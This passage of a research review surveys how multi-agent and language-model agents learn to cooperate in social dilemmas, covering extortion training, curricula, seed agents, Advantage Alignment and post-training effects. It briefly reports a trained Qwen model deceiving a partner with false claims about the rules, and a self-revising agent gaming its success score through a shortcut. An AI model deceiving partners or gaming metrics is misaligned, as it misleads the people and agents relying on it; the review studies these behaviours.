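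Finally, two extortionists trained against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating more, so both cooperated more within each game, and learning across games strengthened this effect. PPI agents learned to cooperate. A2C agents also moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later fell into mutual defection. This stage had no fixed partners, so A2C agents may need them to keep cooperating, although the training settings also differed from those in the mixed pool.

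In the mixed pool, fixed partners keep rewarding the learning agents for adapting, which leaves these agents open to extortion. Their attempts to extort one another push them towards cooperation.

### Removing the varied pool

When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed partners and trained learning agents only against each other, both algorithms ended in mutual defection. For PPI, they also replaced the warm-start games with games of purely random moves, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. A2C had no warm start in the first place, so its defection was due to the change in the training pool.

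In a second ablation, the pool and rewards stayed the same, but each agent received information identifying its partner, either a fixed partner's five probabilities or a marker for another learning agent. Cooperation collapsed again, probably because an agent that recognises another learner can keep a separate policy for that case. It then has no need to adapt during the game, and its partner gains nothing by trying to influence it. Variety therefore helped only when agents had to work out whom they were facing.

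Neither ablation shows whether agents that learned to cooperate in the mixed pool would keep cooperating without the fixed partners. It is also unclear whether the agents reached a cooperative equilibrium. Weis and colleagues prove that PPI has stable points, but they define these by how well each agent's network predicts the games, not by whether an agent could gain by changing its policy. Every game also had exactly 100 rounds, so an agent that can count them has a reason to defect at the end. Weis and colleagues consider their networks too small for this to matter, but it could matter for larger models.

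Alexander Meulemans, a member of the team, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce these dynamics with GRPO, a standard algorithm for training language models, but the experiments used only small recurrent networks in a single game.

### Partners that make up for a bad start

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of using extortion as a route to cooperation. Its groups contained both naive learners, which updated their policies after each batch of games, and learning-aware agents, which observed many batches in a row and could learn to influence how others learned (a form of opponent shaping).

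Groups that mixed learning-aware agents with naive learners learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Agents in the mixed groups came to cooperate even if they began by always defecting, so suitable partners can make a cooperative starting policy unnecessary. Always defecting is not an equilibrium in a mixed group because a learning-aware agent can gain by extorting the naive learners.

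These results came from exact gradients in a small game. Removing the naive learners also led to defection when neural networks learned from sampled games. Training in the mixed group did not produce cooperation with every learning rule. An earlier method, M-FOS, still ended in defection because it gave too much weight to rewards in the current game relative to the effect on later games.

### Teammates who share the reward

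A beginner's teammates also affect what it learns when agents share one reward. Bhati, Gottipati and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning for Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. They trained a pair of agents for 10,000 episodes and saved copies of one after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 episodes. They then paired a new student with each of these frozen copies.

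All three frozen teammates led to higher team rewards than a partner that was also learning from scratch, perhaps because their behavior stayed the same while the student learned. The least-trained teammate led to the highest team reward, but its student delivered almost no soup. The medium-trained teammate led to about the same team reward by the end, and its student delivered the most soup. Deliveries are an imperfect measure of learning, since a student that only brings onions to the pot is also helping.

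Bhati and colleagues also gave students all three teammates in turn, for about 3,333 episodes each. Going from the most to the least skilled teammate produced a higher final team reward than the reverse order. But the reward was higher only in the last third of training, when those students were with the least skilled teammate, which gave the highest team reward anyway. The study covered five runs and did not test the students with a common new partner, so the result may reflect their last teammate rather than what they had learned.

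Later work tests agents with teammates they have never met. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) creates new teammates throughout training, choosing ones with which the learner does much worse than an ideal partner would. If a teammate could score 100 with its ideal partner but scores 40 with the learner, the learner could still gain 60 points. The curriculum therefore follows the learner's current weaknesses rather than a fixed order of skill.

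Maximising this gap alone can produce saboteurs, which play badly except in situations their ideal partner would bring about. A learner paired with a saboteur scores poorly whatever it does, so it learns little. ROTATE therefore also rewards teammates that can do well with a suitable partner from any situation that arises in training. With unfamiliar teammates, it clearly outperformed earlier methods in Overcooked and a food-gathering game.

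### Defecting first and cooperating later

Agents can also decide when to change partners. In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), 20 Q-learners played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 20 rounds per episode. After each round, either agent could leave. If either did, both received a random new partner that knew nothing about their past. Each agent learned one policy for its first round with a partner and another for all later rounds.

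| Episodes | What most agents learned |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | To defect in the first round with a new partner |
| 100 to 10,000 | To defect more in later rounds too |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | To leave partners that defect in later rounds |
| 100,000 to 1 million | To cooperate or play tit-for-tat in later rounds |
| Beyond 1 million | To keep to this pattern, with cooperation reaching about 75 per cent |

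In the control version, which paired agents at random every round, they quickly learned to defect and never recovered.

The first-round defection helps protect the later cooperation. An agent received 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. If strangers cooperated at once, an agent could exploit one partner, leave, and exploit another, receiving 5 every round. When each new partnership starts with mutual defection, an exploiter receives 1 in the first round and 5 in the second, the same total as two rounds of mutual cooperation. In practice the exploiter does worse, because cooperators stay together and defectors are mostly left with each other.

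When Russell and colleagues allowed a separate policy for the second round as well, agents mostly defected in both of the first two rounds, and cooperation reached only about 60 per cent after 10 million episodes. Two rounds of defection should deter exploitation even more strongly, since 5 + 1 + 1 is less than 3 + 3 + 3. Cooperation was therefore probably lower because the more complicated policy is harder to learn, which is close to Russell and colleagues' own explanation.

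This counts against the view that agents must cooperate early to cooperate later. The population mostly defected for a long time before cooperation spread, and it kept defecting against strangers even afterwards. However, Russell and colleagues did not vary the starting policies, so a cooperative start might still have helped. In the run they describe in detail, by episode 100 four agents were already getting as much reward as full cooperation gives, and such early pairs may have helped cooperation spread.

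### Seed agents that persuade their teammates

Language models can influence their partners through argument as well as reward. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained "seed" agents for the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, teammates speak in turn and then decide by majority vote whether their team cooperates. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. In some rounds, these points are multiplied by up to ten.

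Hsing and colleagues used a larger model, Kimi-K2, to generate training examples from 10,000 games set in five scenarios, such as a pandemic or a climate negotiation. They instructed it to respond to teammates' points and to argue for cooperation even after the other team had exploited them. They filtered out examples that argued for retaliation and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the rest. They then placed the fine-tuned models, or seeds, among unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B in versions of the game that had not appeared in training. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on general reasoning problems.

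| Seeds in a team of five | Cooperation with seeds | Seeds that only state their vote | Control models instead of seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | – | 25% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 41% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% | 35% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 29% |

The seeds' arguments account for most of the effect, since cooperation fell sharply when the seeds could only announce their votes. Persuasion can also spread defection. A single seed trained to argue for defecting reduced cooperation among unmodified LLaMA models from 62 to 13 per cent.

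To see whether cooperation would last, Hsing and colleagues waited until teams were cooperating at a high, stable rate and then replaced the seeds with unmodified models. Cooperation fell from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent in teams with one seed, and from 100 to 82.5 per cent in teams with three. Both final rates are far above the 24.8 per cent in teams that never had a seed, but the comparison favours the seeded teams because the test included only those that had already reached high cooperation. The remaining agents could also still see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have been continuing a visible pattern rather than showing a lasting change. Cooperation persisted almost fully when the game was framed as a story, such as the pandemic, and fell more when it was abstract.

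Seeds had less influence when agents met in pairs. In Sugarscape, a simulated world of 100 agents that must trade sugar and spice to survive, either side can break an agreed trade. Hsing and colleagues made 20, 40 or 50 per cent of the population seeds and gave the other agents neutral instructions. Trades between two neutral agents succeeded 34.8 per cent of the time without seeds and 38.2 per cent when half the population were seeds, with no improvement at 20 or 40 per cent. Late in the simulation, the success rate was 17.9 per cent without seeds and 55.3 per cent with half, though these figures cover only the agents still alive.

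Hsing and colleagues also tested populations instructed to exploit others, but in these tests they compared 100 seeds with 100 unmodified models. The seeds completed 91.5 per cent of trades and the unmodified models 21.6 per cent. The seeds' training therefore withstood hostile instructions, but this does not show that a few seeds could get a population of exploiters to cooperate.

### Kind partners and varied partners

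Seed agents rely on kindness, as does a single prosocial agent in a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, however, a selfish partner earns more by joining the prosocial agent. In the Red-Black Game, the seeds' teammates would score more points in any round by defecting, and the seeds' training discourages threats of retaliation. The unmodified models changed their votes in response to arguments, but they weren't trained on the game's rewards. With that training, they might learn to ignore the seeds. A team that follows the seeds is also easy to exploit, because it loses 6 points per round instead of 3 against a team that always defects.

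The random partners of Weis and colleagues and the naive learners of Meulemans and colleagues promote cooperation without being cooperative themselves, because they make it profitable to adapt to others or to influence them. In both studies, agents trained without these partners ended in mutual defection. The agents of Russell and colleagues learned to cooperate without cooperative or specially varied partners, but they had to be able to leave. Only Hsing and colleagues removed the helpful partners after cooperation had emerged, so it is unknown how long agents trained in a varied pool would keep cooperating without it.

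## Language models that start out cooperative and are then trained on their own reward

Before a language model plays its first game, it has already learned habits from human writing and assistant training. If those habits are cooperative, it starts with the sort of policy that small networks get from pretraining or carefully chosen partners. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether a cooperative starting policy lasts under naive multi-agent learning. They trained models from three families in three games, and all of them became greedy.

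### Three games for two language models

The first game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This game probably appears in the models' training data, so the prompts left out its name and labeled the actions A and B instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each agent values each kind of item at either 1 or 10 points apiece, and both agents know all the values. They state at the same time how many of each kind they want. If their requests for one kind add up to more than ten, they split those items in proportion to their requests.

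The Trust-and-Split game also lets the agents talk. They divide ten coins, and each sees only its own rock-paper-scissors hand. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message before requesting coins. Both earn the most points over many rounds if they reveal their hands truthfully and give all the coins to the agent with the winning hand.

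| Average reward per agent per round | Both greedy | Best joint play |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 127.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 50 |

### What training on their own reward did

Piche and colleagues used a multi-agent version of GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Each attempt was a ten-round game, and the games being compared shared the same item values or hands. Each model played against itself, with each side trained only on its own reward. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

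In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models rose above the greedy payoff for a while and then fell back. The Llama and Gemma models started those two games with low rewards and went straight to greedy play. Because they showed little cooperation to begin with, their results there are evidence that naive learning leads to greed, but not that it destroys existing cooperation.

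Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a high initial reward is weak evidence of a cooperative habit. Each agent received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 5 and its partner nothing. Two agents that chose A or B by tossing a coin would average 2.25, more than twice the reward for mutual defection. The experiment shows that training removed whatever cooperation the models had, but it doesn't show how much of that cooperation was deliberate.

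Training on their own reward removed some of the models' cooperative behavior. In Trust-and-Split, they still told each other the truth about their hands but asked for all the coins. In Split No-Comm, they learned to ask for every item, including those their partner valued more.

A model that keeps its cooperative habits can still do badly if its partner learns. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with fixed weights. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running at low reasoning effort, accepted these claims. GPT-5 nano accepted similar claims in a single run.

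### Advantage Alignment

As a remedy, Piche and colleagues tried Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) developed for small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. Like LOLA, it is a form of opponent shaping, but it needs far less computation.

An agent's advantage in a round measures how much better it did from that round onwards than it would on average. Ordinary policy gradient methods make an action more likely if the agent's advantage, A¹(t), is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

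A¹(t) + βγA²(t)[γA¹(t − 1) + γ²A¹(t − 2) + …].

Here A²(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The expression in square brackets summarises how well the agent has done so far in the game, with recent rounds counting most. The table shows how the added term changes the probability of an action.

| | Action helps the partner | Action hurts the partner |
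|---|---|---|
| **Agent has done well so far** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Agent has done badly so far** | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose that β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and that cooperating in the second round has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the first round was +2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 1.62. The total is then −1 + 1.62 = 0.62, so the agent learns to cooperate despite its own negative advantage. If its first-round advantage was −2, the total is −1 − 1.62 = −2.62, so it learns to defect. The term thus rewards a form of conditional cooperation.

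Computing the term requires both agents' advantages, so a designer needs access to both agents' rewards during training, but not afterwards. Piche and colleagues found that if β, which sets the term's strength, is too large, agents can inflate the term by making their own results worse. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups that adds one such term for each of the other agents, but the language model experiments had only two players.

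### Payoffs and robustness

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment in eight runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated. Against a partner that always defected, they lost only the first round. The table gives average rewards in the other two games, with the first-named agent's reward first.

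| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The cooperators in Trust-and-Split were models trained on the sum of both agents' rewards, which gave equal weight to each agent's reward. They earned 49.9 each when paired with each other, close to the maximum, but when they were paired with greedy agents, the greedy agents earned nearly three times as much as they did. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned less together than the cooperators did, but were better protected against greedy agents. They also exploited partners that cooperated unconditionally.

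Two of the eight runs in each of these games ended at the greedy payoff. The other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split. The failed runs developed a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate answers and those used in training, so technical problems may have contributed to the failures as much as the incentives did.

In a tougher robustness test, Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them with ordinary GRPO. The new agents could not exploit the frozen ones and learned to cooperate. So the same naive learning that made models greedy in self-play taught them to cooperate when their partner already reciprocated. This suggests that cooperating is a good reply to these policies, as a cooperative equilibrium requires. A withdrawal test would instead have let both agents keep learning without the added term.

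### The buffer of past agents

Each agent played half of its training games against an earlier version of itself, drawn from a stored buffer, instead of its current version. Piche and colleagues ran three ablations, each with three runs per game, to see what this and the other parts of the method contributed.

| Average reward | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
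| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games that share values or hands | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The buffer was essential in Split No-Comm and made little difference elsewhere. Piche and colleagues think it prevents collapse by keeping the opponents varied. It might also preserve some influence of the starting policy, since the earliest stored versions are closest to the original model. But the buffer alone was not enough to maintain cooperation, as the agents became greedy in every run without the added term.

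### Does the cooperative start still contribute?

No run directly tests how a model's initial habits affect whether it learns to cooperate. Every successful run began from the same Qwen model, and none began from a model that had already become greedy. Piche and colleagues tried Olmo3 7B in Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, but all three runs broke down into malformed text. This failure is better evidence about the settings than about the model's initial habits.

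Indirect evidence suggests that a cooperative start may not be necessary. Duque and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train small recurrent networks, which had not been trained on any text about cooperation, on a 16-round prisoner's dilemma. Over ten runs, the networks learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. In Trust-and-Split, learning in the ablation that earned 27.0 stalled near the original model's policy, so that policy was probably earning about as much as greedy play. The full method still reached 41.3, which also hints that a cooperative start wasn't needed. But the Qwen model may have started with other useful traits, such as honesty about its hand and an understanding of the rules.

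The method needs some variety in behaviour. Duque and colleagues prove that the added term is zero when the two policies form an equilibrium, and always defecting is an equilibrium. If both agents defect in every round, every game has the same outcome, so all the advantages are zero and neither agent learns anything. A newly initialised network avoids this problem because it still tries both actions.

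*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes small Qwen3 models trained with GRPO in a simulated trading market. By the end of two runs with the smallest model, all the games in each group earned the same return, so training could no longer change its policy, however its rival behaved. The 1.7-billion-parameter model kept more variety across its games but still ended at the uncooperative equilibrium, even under conditions meant to favour learned punishment.

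An experiment could train one copy of a model until it is greedy, apply Advantage Alignment to both that copy and the original, and compare the results. The greedy copy would need to keep making some random choices. Otherwise, if it failed to learn to cooperate, the cause might be too little variety in its choices rather than the loss of its cooperative habits.

### What ordinary post-training does to cooperation

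Developers rarely train language models on games like these, but they do train them further after the models have learned from raw text. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined how this post-training affects cooperation. It compared three stages of models from seven open families: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and an "aligned" version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

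Averaged over six games, seeing the longer history reduced cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 in the fine-tuned models and 10.9 in the aligned models. In six of the seven families, cooperation fell more in the post-trained versions than in the base model. The exception was InternLM2, where it fell by 7.6 points in the base model and by less than 3 in each post-trained version. Most of the extra drop appeared with fine-tuning on examples, and the further drop in the aligned models could be due to chance.

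A longer record contains more defections to respond to. Liu and colleagues suggest that when one model responds by cooperating less, its partner cooperates less in response. Post-training may make models quicker to withdraw cooperation or slower to resume it.

With 40 rounds visible, the post-trained models also cooperated less overall. These rates are averages over four payoff levels:

| | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
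|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (a prisoner's dilemma) | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteering | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joint project (a stag hunt) | 87% | 76% | 78% |

As one would expect, cooperation held up best in the joint project, which is a stag hunt, and fell furthest in the donation game, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

The base models are less suitable as cooperative starting points than their cooperation rates suggest. In the donation game, the average of 54 per cent combines three models that cooperated in more than 80 per cent of decisions at every payoff level, two that stayed between 41 and 50 per cent, and two that almost never cooperated. SmolLM2's base model cooperated more than 99 per cent of the time whatever the payoffs, yet in the traveller's dilemma, where the cooperative choice is a high claim, it made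 nearly the lowest claims possible. It may have favoured a particular position in the list of options. Post-training lowered such a model's cooperation partly by making it start responding to the game.

The models' cooperation also depended surprisingly little on whether they were told to expect another round. Liu and colleagues gave them identical past records and told them either that the current round was the last or that another was 99 per cent likely. In the public goods game, they contributed 73.7 per cent of the time in the last round and 73.2 per cent otherwise. Agents in a cooperative equilibrium of this game should stop contributing in a known last round. The prospect of more rounds raised cooperation much only in the shared-resource game, by 15 points on average and by 25 in the aligned models.

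An assistant model's answers to a single question about a game are a poor guide to whether it would make a good warm start. In the volunteering game, the aligned models volunteered slightly more often than the fine-tuned ones in one-shot decisions but 7 percentage points less often in repeated play. A designer would need to let copies of the model play many rounds with a long visible history and check whether they resume cooperating after a defection.

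Further training does not always reduce cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. When the models could see 40 past rounds, cooperation fell from 54 per cent in the base model to 39 per cent after training on human preferences. It then rose to 56 per cent after reinforcement learning on instruction following, and stayed above 54 per cent through later training on mathematics and programming. None of these stages rewarded cooperation in the games. The effect of a longer history was stronger than in the base model after every later stage, though by only about 1 point after one of the programming stages.

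### Training in a more cooperative start

Developers can also strengthen cooperation deliberately, as with the seed agents. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples from a public goods game that showed reasoning about long-term consequences. When the model could see 80 rounds of history, this raised cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points in four games, three of which had not appeared in the training examples. They chose the examples for their reasoning, not the action taken, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate by imitation. The model was not trained further, so the result does not show whether the increase in cooperation would last if the model were then trained on its own reward.

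Prosocial training can also make a model too forgiving. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained to be prosocial or antisocial in a trust game, where a player sends money to someone who may or may not return it. With no record of the other player, the prosocial models sent more. After a record of three exploitative exchanges, both kinds sent nothing. After a record of ten, the antisocial models still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial ones sent $4.30. A record of ten fair exchanges narrowed the gap, with the antisocial models sending $7.30 and the prosocial ones about $8.60.

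### Starting habits of more recent models

More recent models seem to start out with a stronger tendency to cooperate conditionally. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated on average 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners that had a good reputation (62 per cent) than with those that had a bad one (42 per cent). Such models may be harder to exploit than GPT-OSS-120B was, and their starting behaviour is closer to the reciprocity that Advantage Alignment teaches. But these tests did not train the models on the game's rewards. *CoopEval* (2026) predicts that independent training on one-shot dilemmas would push models towards defection, as it does with simpler learners.

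Models still start out with very different habits. In a weak-link game, where the least cooperative choice limits what everyone earns, *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned 5 points every time, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62 and sometimes lost 6.

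## Teaching language models through a sequence of games

A language model can go through a curriculum without any change to its weights. It plays a practice game, reads a written lesson about what happened, and then plays the next game with that lesson in its prompt. Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) tried this in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, using a series of games meant to teach cooperation. Agents that went through the whole series earned 27.4 per cent less in the final game than agents with no practice.

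### The final game and the four conditions

In the final game, four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, and the agents shared it equally. Contributing a token therefore cost an agent 0.6 tokens, because it got 0.4 back, but made the group 0.6 tokens richer. The agents then saw what everyone had contributed and could spend tokens to punish one another, with each token spent taking three from the punished agent.

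The full curriculum began with three games: a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version of it, and a public goods game without punishment. Each was meant to last three rounds, although a sample lesson describes six rounds of the third game. Madmoun and Lahlou randomly assigned four open models from 2024 (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) to the player roles. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 analysed the results and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences. The agents read all the lessons so far before the next game.

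| Preparation for the final game | Trials | Average payoff in tokens | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 30 | 211.7 | 22.7 |
| Public goods game without punishment | 30 | 199.0 | 52.8 |
| Full curriculum's games in random order | 30 | 182.0 | 39.8 |
| Full curriculum | 29 | 153.6 | 40.1 |

The gap between the control and the full curriculum is much too large to be due to chance, but the smaller gap between the control and the single practice game could be. The effect of the order is harder to judge because the final game came third instead of last in at least one of the scrambled trials, so those agents had read only two lessons before it instead of three. The scrambled groups may have done better than the full curriculum partly because they had fewer lessons to follow.

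### What was wrong with the lessons

In its lessons, Claude recommended defection more and more firmly. After the two-player game, it suggested either cooperating unconditionally or defecting from the start. After the four-player game, it concluded that "preemptive defection from round 1 is the dominant strategy". This advice was doubtful even for that game, in which all four agents had cooperated at first. Each agent earns 9 points in a round when everyone cooperates and 3 when everyone defects. After the third game, Claude wrote that immediate defection was best when there was no punishment or communication. That lesson did not apply to the final game, which had punishment.

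The agents followed the lessons anyway. In the first round of the final game, one DeepSeek agent justified defecting immediately in almost the same words as Claude's second lesson. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism", meaning that agents learn to expect defection in very short games and carry that expectation into a longer game where cooperation has a better chance. In the latest version of their preprint, from March 2026, they classed 62 per cent of the reasoning traces from agents given the curriculum as showing learned pessimism, compared with under 5 per cent from agents without the curriculum. Some of that difference follows from the design, since agents in the control group had no earlier games from which to learn pessimism.

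Pessimism was partly rational in the final game. The agents knew that it would last ten rounds, and selfish agents that reason backwards from the last round would neither contribute nor punish. The threat of punishment can still make full contribution an equilibrium, because an agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 12, and the other three can more than cancel this gain by spending five tokens between them. But a purely selfish agent would have no reason to carry out the threat in the last round, since it would gain nothing by punishing.

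The preprint also describes an ablation that replaced the strategic lessons with neutral ones. The average payoff rose to 251.1, well above both the full curriculum and the control. The harm therefore came from the strategic advice more than from exposure to the earlier games. This is expected because the weights were fixed and the prompt for each game contained only that game's history, so an earlier game could affect a later one only through the lessons. It is unclear why neutral lessons did better than no lessons.

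Two features of the procedure made bad advice likely. Claude was told to give specific, actionable guidance for future games, but its instructions did not describe the next game. The agents also received each lesson without any prior check that it improved play.

### Payoff and cooperation in a game with punishment

Punishment also lowers payoffs, so the falling payoffs don't by themselves show that cooperation fell. Each agent ends the ten rounds with 200 tokens if nobody contributes or punishes, and with 320 if everybody contributes everything and nobody punishes. The full curriculum's average of 153.6 is below both, so defection alone can't explain it. Each token spent on punishment lowers the group's total payoff by four tokens, or one per agent on average. Groups of four must therefore have spent an average of at least 46 tokens on punishment over the ten rounds, or nearly 12 per agent,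 and more if their members contributed anything.

Agents in the control groups contributed more, and for longer, than those with the full curriculum. But the payoffs do not show how much of the 58-token gap came from lower contributions and how much from extra punishment. The control groups may have punished heavily too. Before the last round, an agent in one of them noted that contributions had averaged about 12 tokens and complained of heavy punishment. A group that contributed 12 tokens each throughout would earn 272 tokens per agent before punishment, about 60 more than the control groups averaged.

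The preprint reports cooperation rates of 0.0 per cent alongside these payoffs but doesn't define the rate. It cannot be the share of tokens contributed, because the agents given neutral lessons earned 251.1 tokens on average, and to do so they must have contributed at least 8.5 of their 20 tokens per round, even if they never punished. The rate might count only agents that contributed everything, or only those above some cut-off. Either way, it could stay at zero while contributions changed a great deal.

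The same problem affects another test with OpenAI models from 2024, in which the pot grew by a factor of 4. The reported cooperation rate was 0.0 per cent without communication, with an average payoff of 192.1, and 100.0 per cent with one-word messages, with a payoff of 480. Full contribution would have yielded 800 over ten rounds and 480 over six, but agents that contributed nothing could have earned at most 120 over six rounds. So unless the two conditions differed in length, at least one of the rates measures something other than the share contributed. A factor of 4 also returns a full token to the contributor for each token contributed, so contributing doesn't reduce an agent's own payoff and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

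Punishment can also keep contributions high. In the public goods game that *Avalon-M1* describes, the smaller model contributed 94 to 97 per cent of its tokens throughout training when the game had a punishment stage. Without one, contributions peaked at 81 per cent, fell to 31 per cent and recovered to about half. These figures don't include the tokens lost to punishment. If punishment raises everyone's contribution by 12 tokens a round, each agent gains 7.2, but the group is worse off if punishment uses up more than 7.2 tokens per agent.

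### Starting with coordination

None of the four conditions began with a game in which cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates. Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that their choice of games may have caused the pessimism, and they suggest starting with coordination games instead. The result is therefore evidence against curricula that open with short prisoner's dilemmas, but we can infer little from it about curricula that open with a stag hunt.

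They ran a stag hunt separately, to test communication. Four agents earned 10 points each if all hunted stag, while hunting hare always earned 3. Hunting stag is worthwhile if the chance that the other three all do so is above 30 per cent, or about 67 per cent for each if they choose independently. Groups of four different models never cooperated without communication. When each agent could first send a single word, usually "stag", the published cooperation rate was 48.3 per cent.

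The true rate was probably about twice the reported figure. The latest preprint gives 96.7 per cent, and the payoffs in another version of the test, with two pairs of related models, also suggest an undercount. The reported rate with messages in that version was 50.0 per cent, but every agent earned 30 points over three rounds, which is possible only if all of them hunted stag every time. One explanation is that the original calculation treated each message and each action as a separate decision. Either way, a one-word message led agents to cooperate, as the curriculum was meant to do, though in an easier game.

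A designer can also give agents a false history of cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues let language models see the last 80 rounds of a trust game, then replaced 78 of those rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested, but it rose less when they left more of the real history in place. The prompt was equally long in every version, so the models were reacting to the content of the record. However, the invented records stayed in view at every decision, so the experiment did not test whether cooperation would last without them.

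Their other ablation may help explain why the lessons had so much influence. Models often cooperated less when they had to write out their reasoning before choosing. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time without written reasoning and 6.9 per cent with it. Madmoun and Lahlou also asked their agents to reason first, which gave the agents a chance to cite the lessons.

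### A prompt curriculum that preserved cooperation

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, taught costly helping in stages, also without changing any weights. Each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its partner can find out which, by paying 0.10 and giving up a simple task worth 0.35, and can then post a warning. If an agent without a warning always picks the unsafe option, the payoffs are as follows:

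| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent helps** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Agent does not help** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a risky stag hunt. By the earlier formula, helping is the better choice only if the partner is more than 90 per cent likely to help too.

Malenfant's method, CREDIT, divides the task into parts and improves the instructions for each one separately. In the first stage, the agent learns to pay for the information while the set-up guarantees that the warning gets through and the partner acts on it. The second stage teaches writing the warning, and the third teaches acting on one. The last stage removes the guarantees, so the agents do everything themselves. A new instruction replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a separate set of cases. Claude's lessons were not tested this way.

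In three runs with each of five models, the agents still paid for information after the supports were gone. Claude Opus 4.8 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 completed the whole sequence almost every time, while the three smaller open models often failed to use the warnings they received.

Malenfant also tried GEPA, an existing method in which a model reviews its own games and scores and rewrites its instructions. It raised Muse's success rate from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but this perfect score hid a loss of cooperation. The share of opportunities in which Muse paid for information fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent, because Muse had learned that the most attractive option was always unsafe and no longer needed help. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

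CREDIT avoids this shortcut by giving agents cases that look identical but have different unsafe options. It also scores instructions differently from GEPA, so comparing the two does not show how much the staging contributed. The strongest models may not need a curriculum for this task, since GPT-5.6 Sol helped and succeeded every time with the original prompt.

### Fine-tuning instead of written lessons

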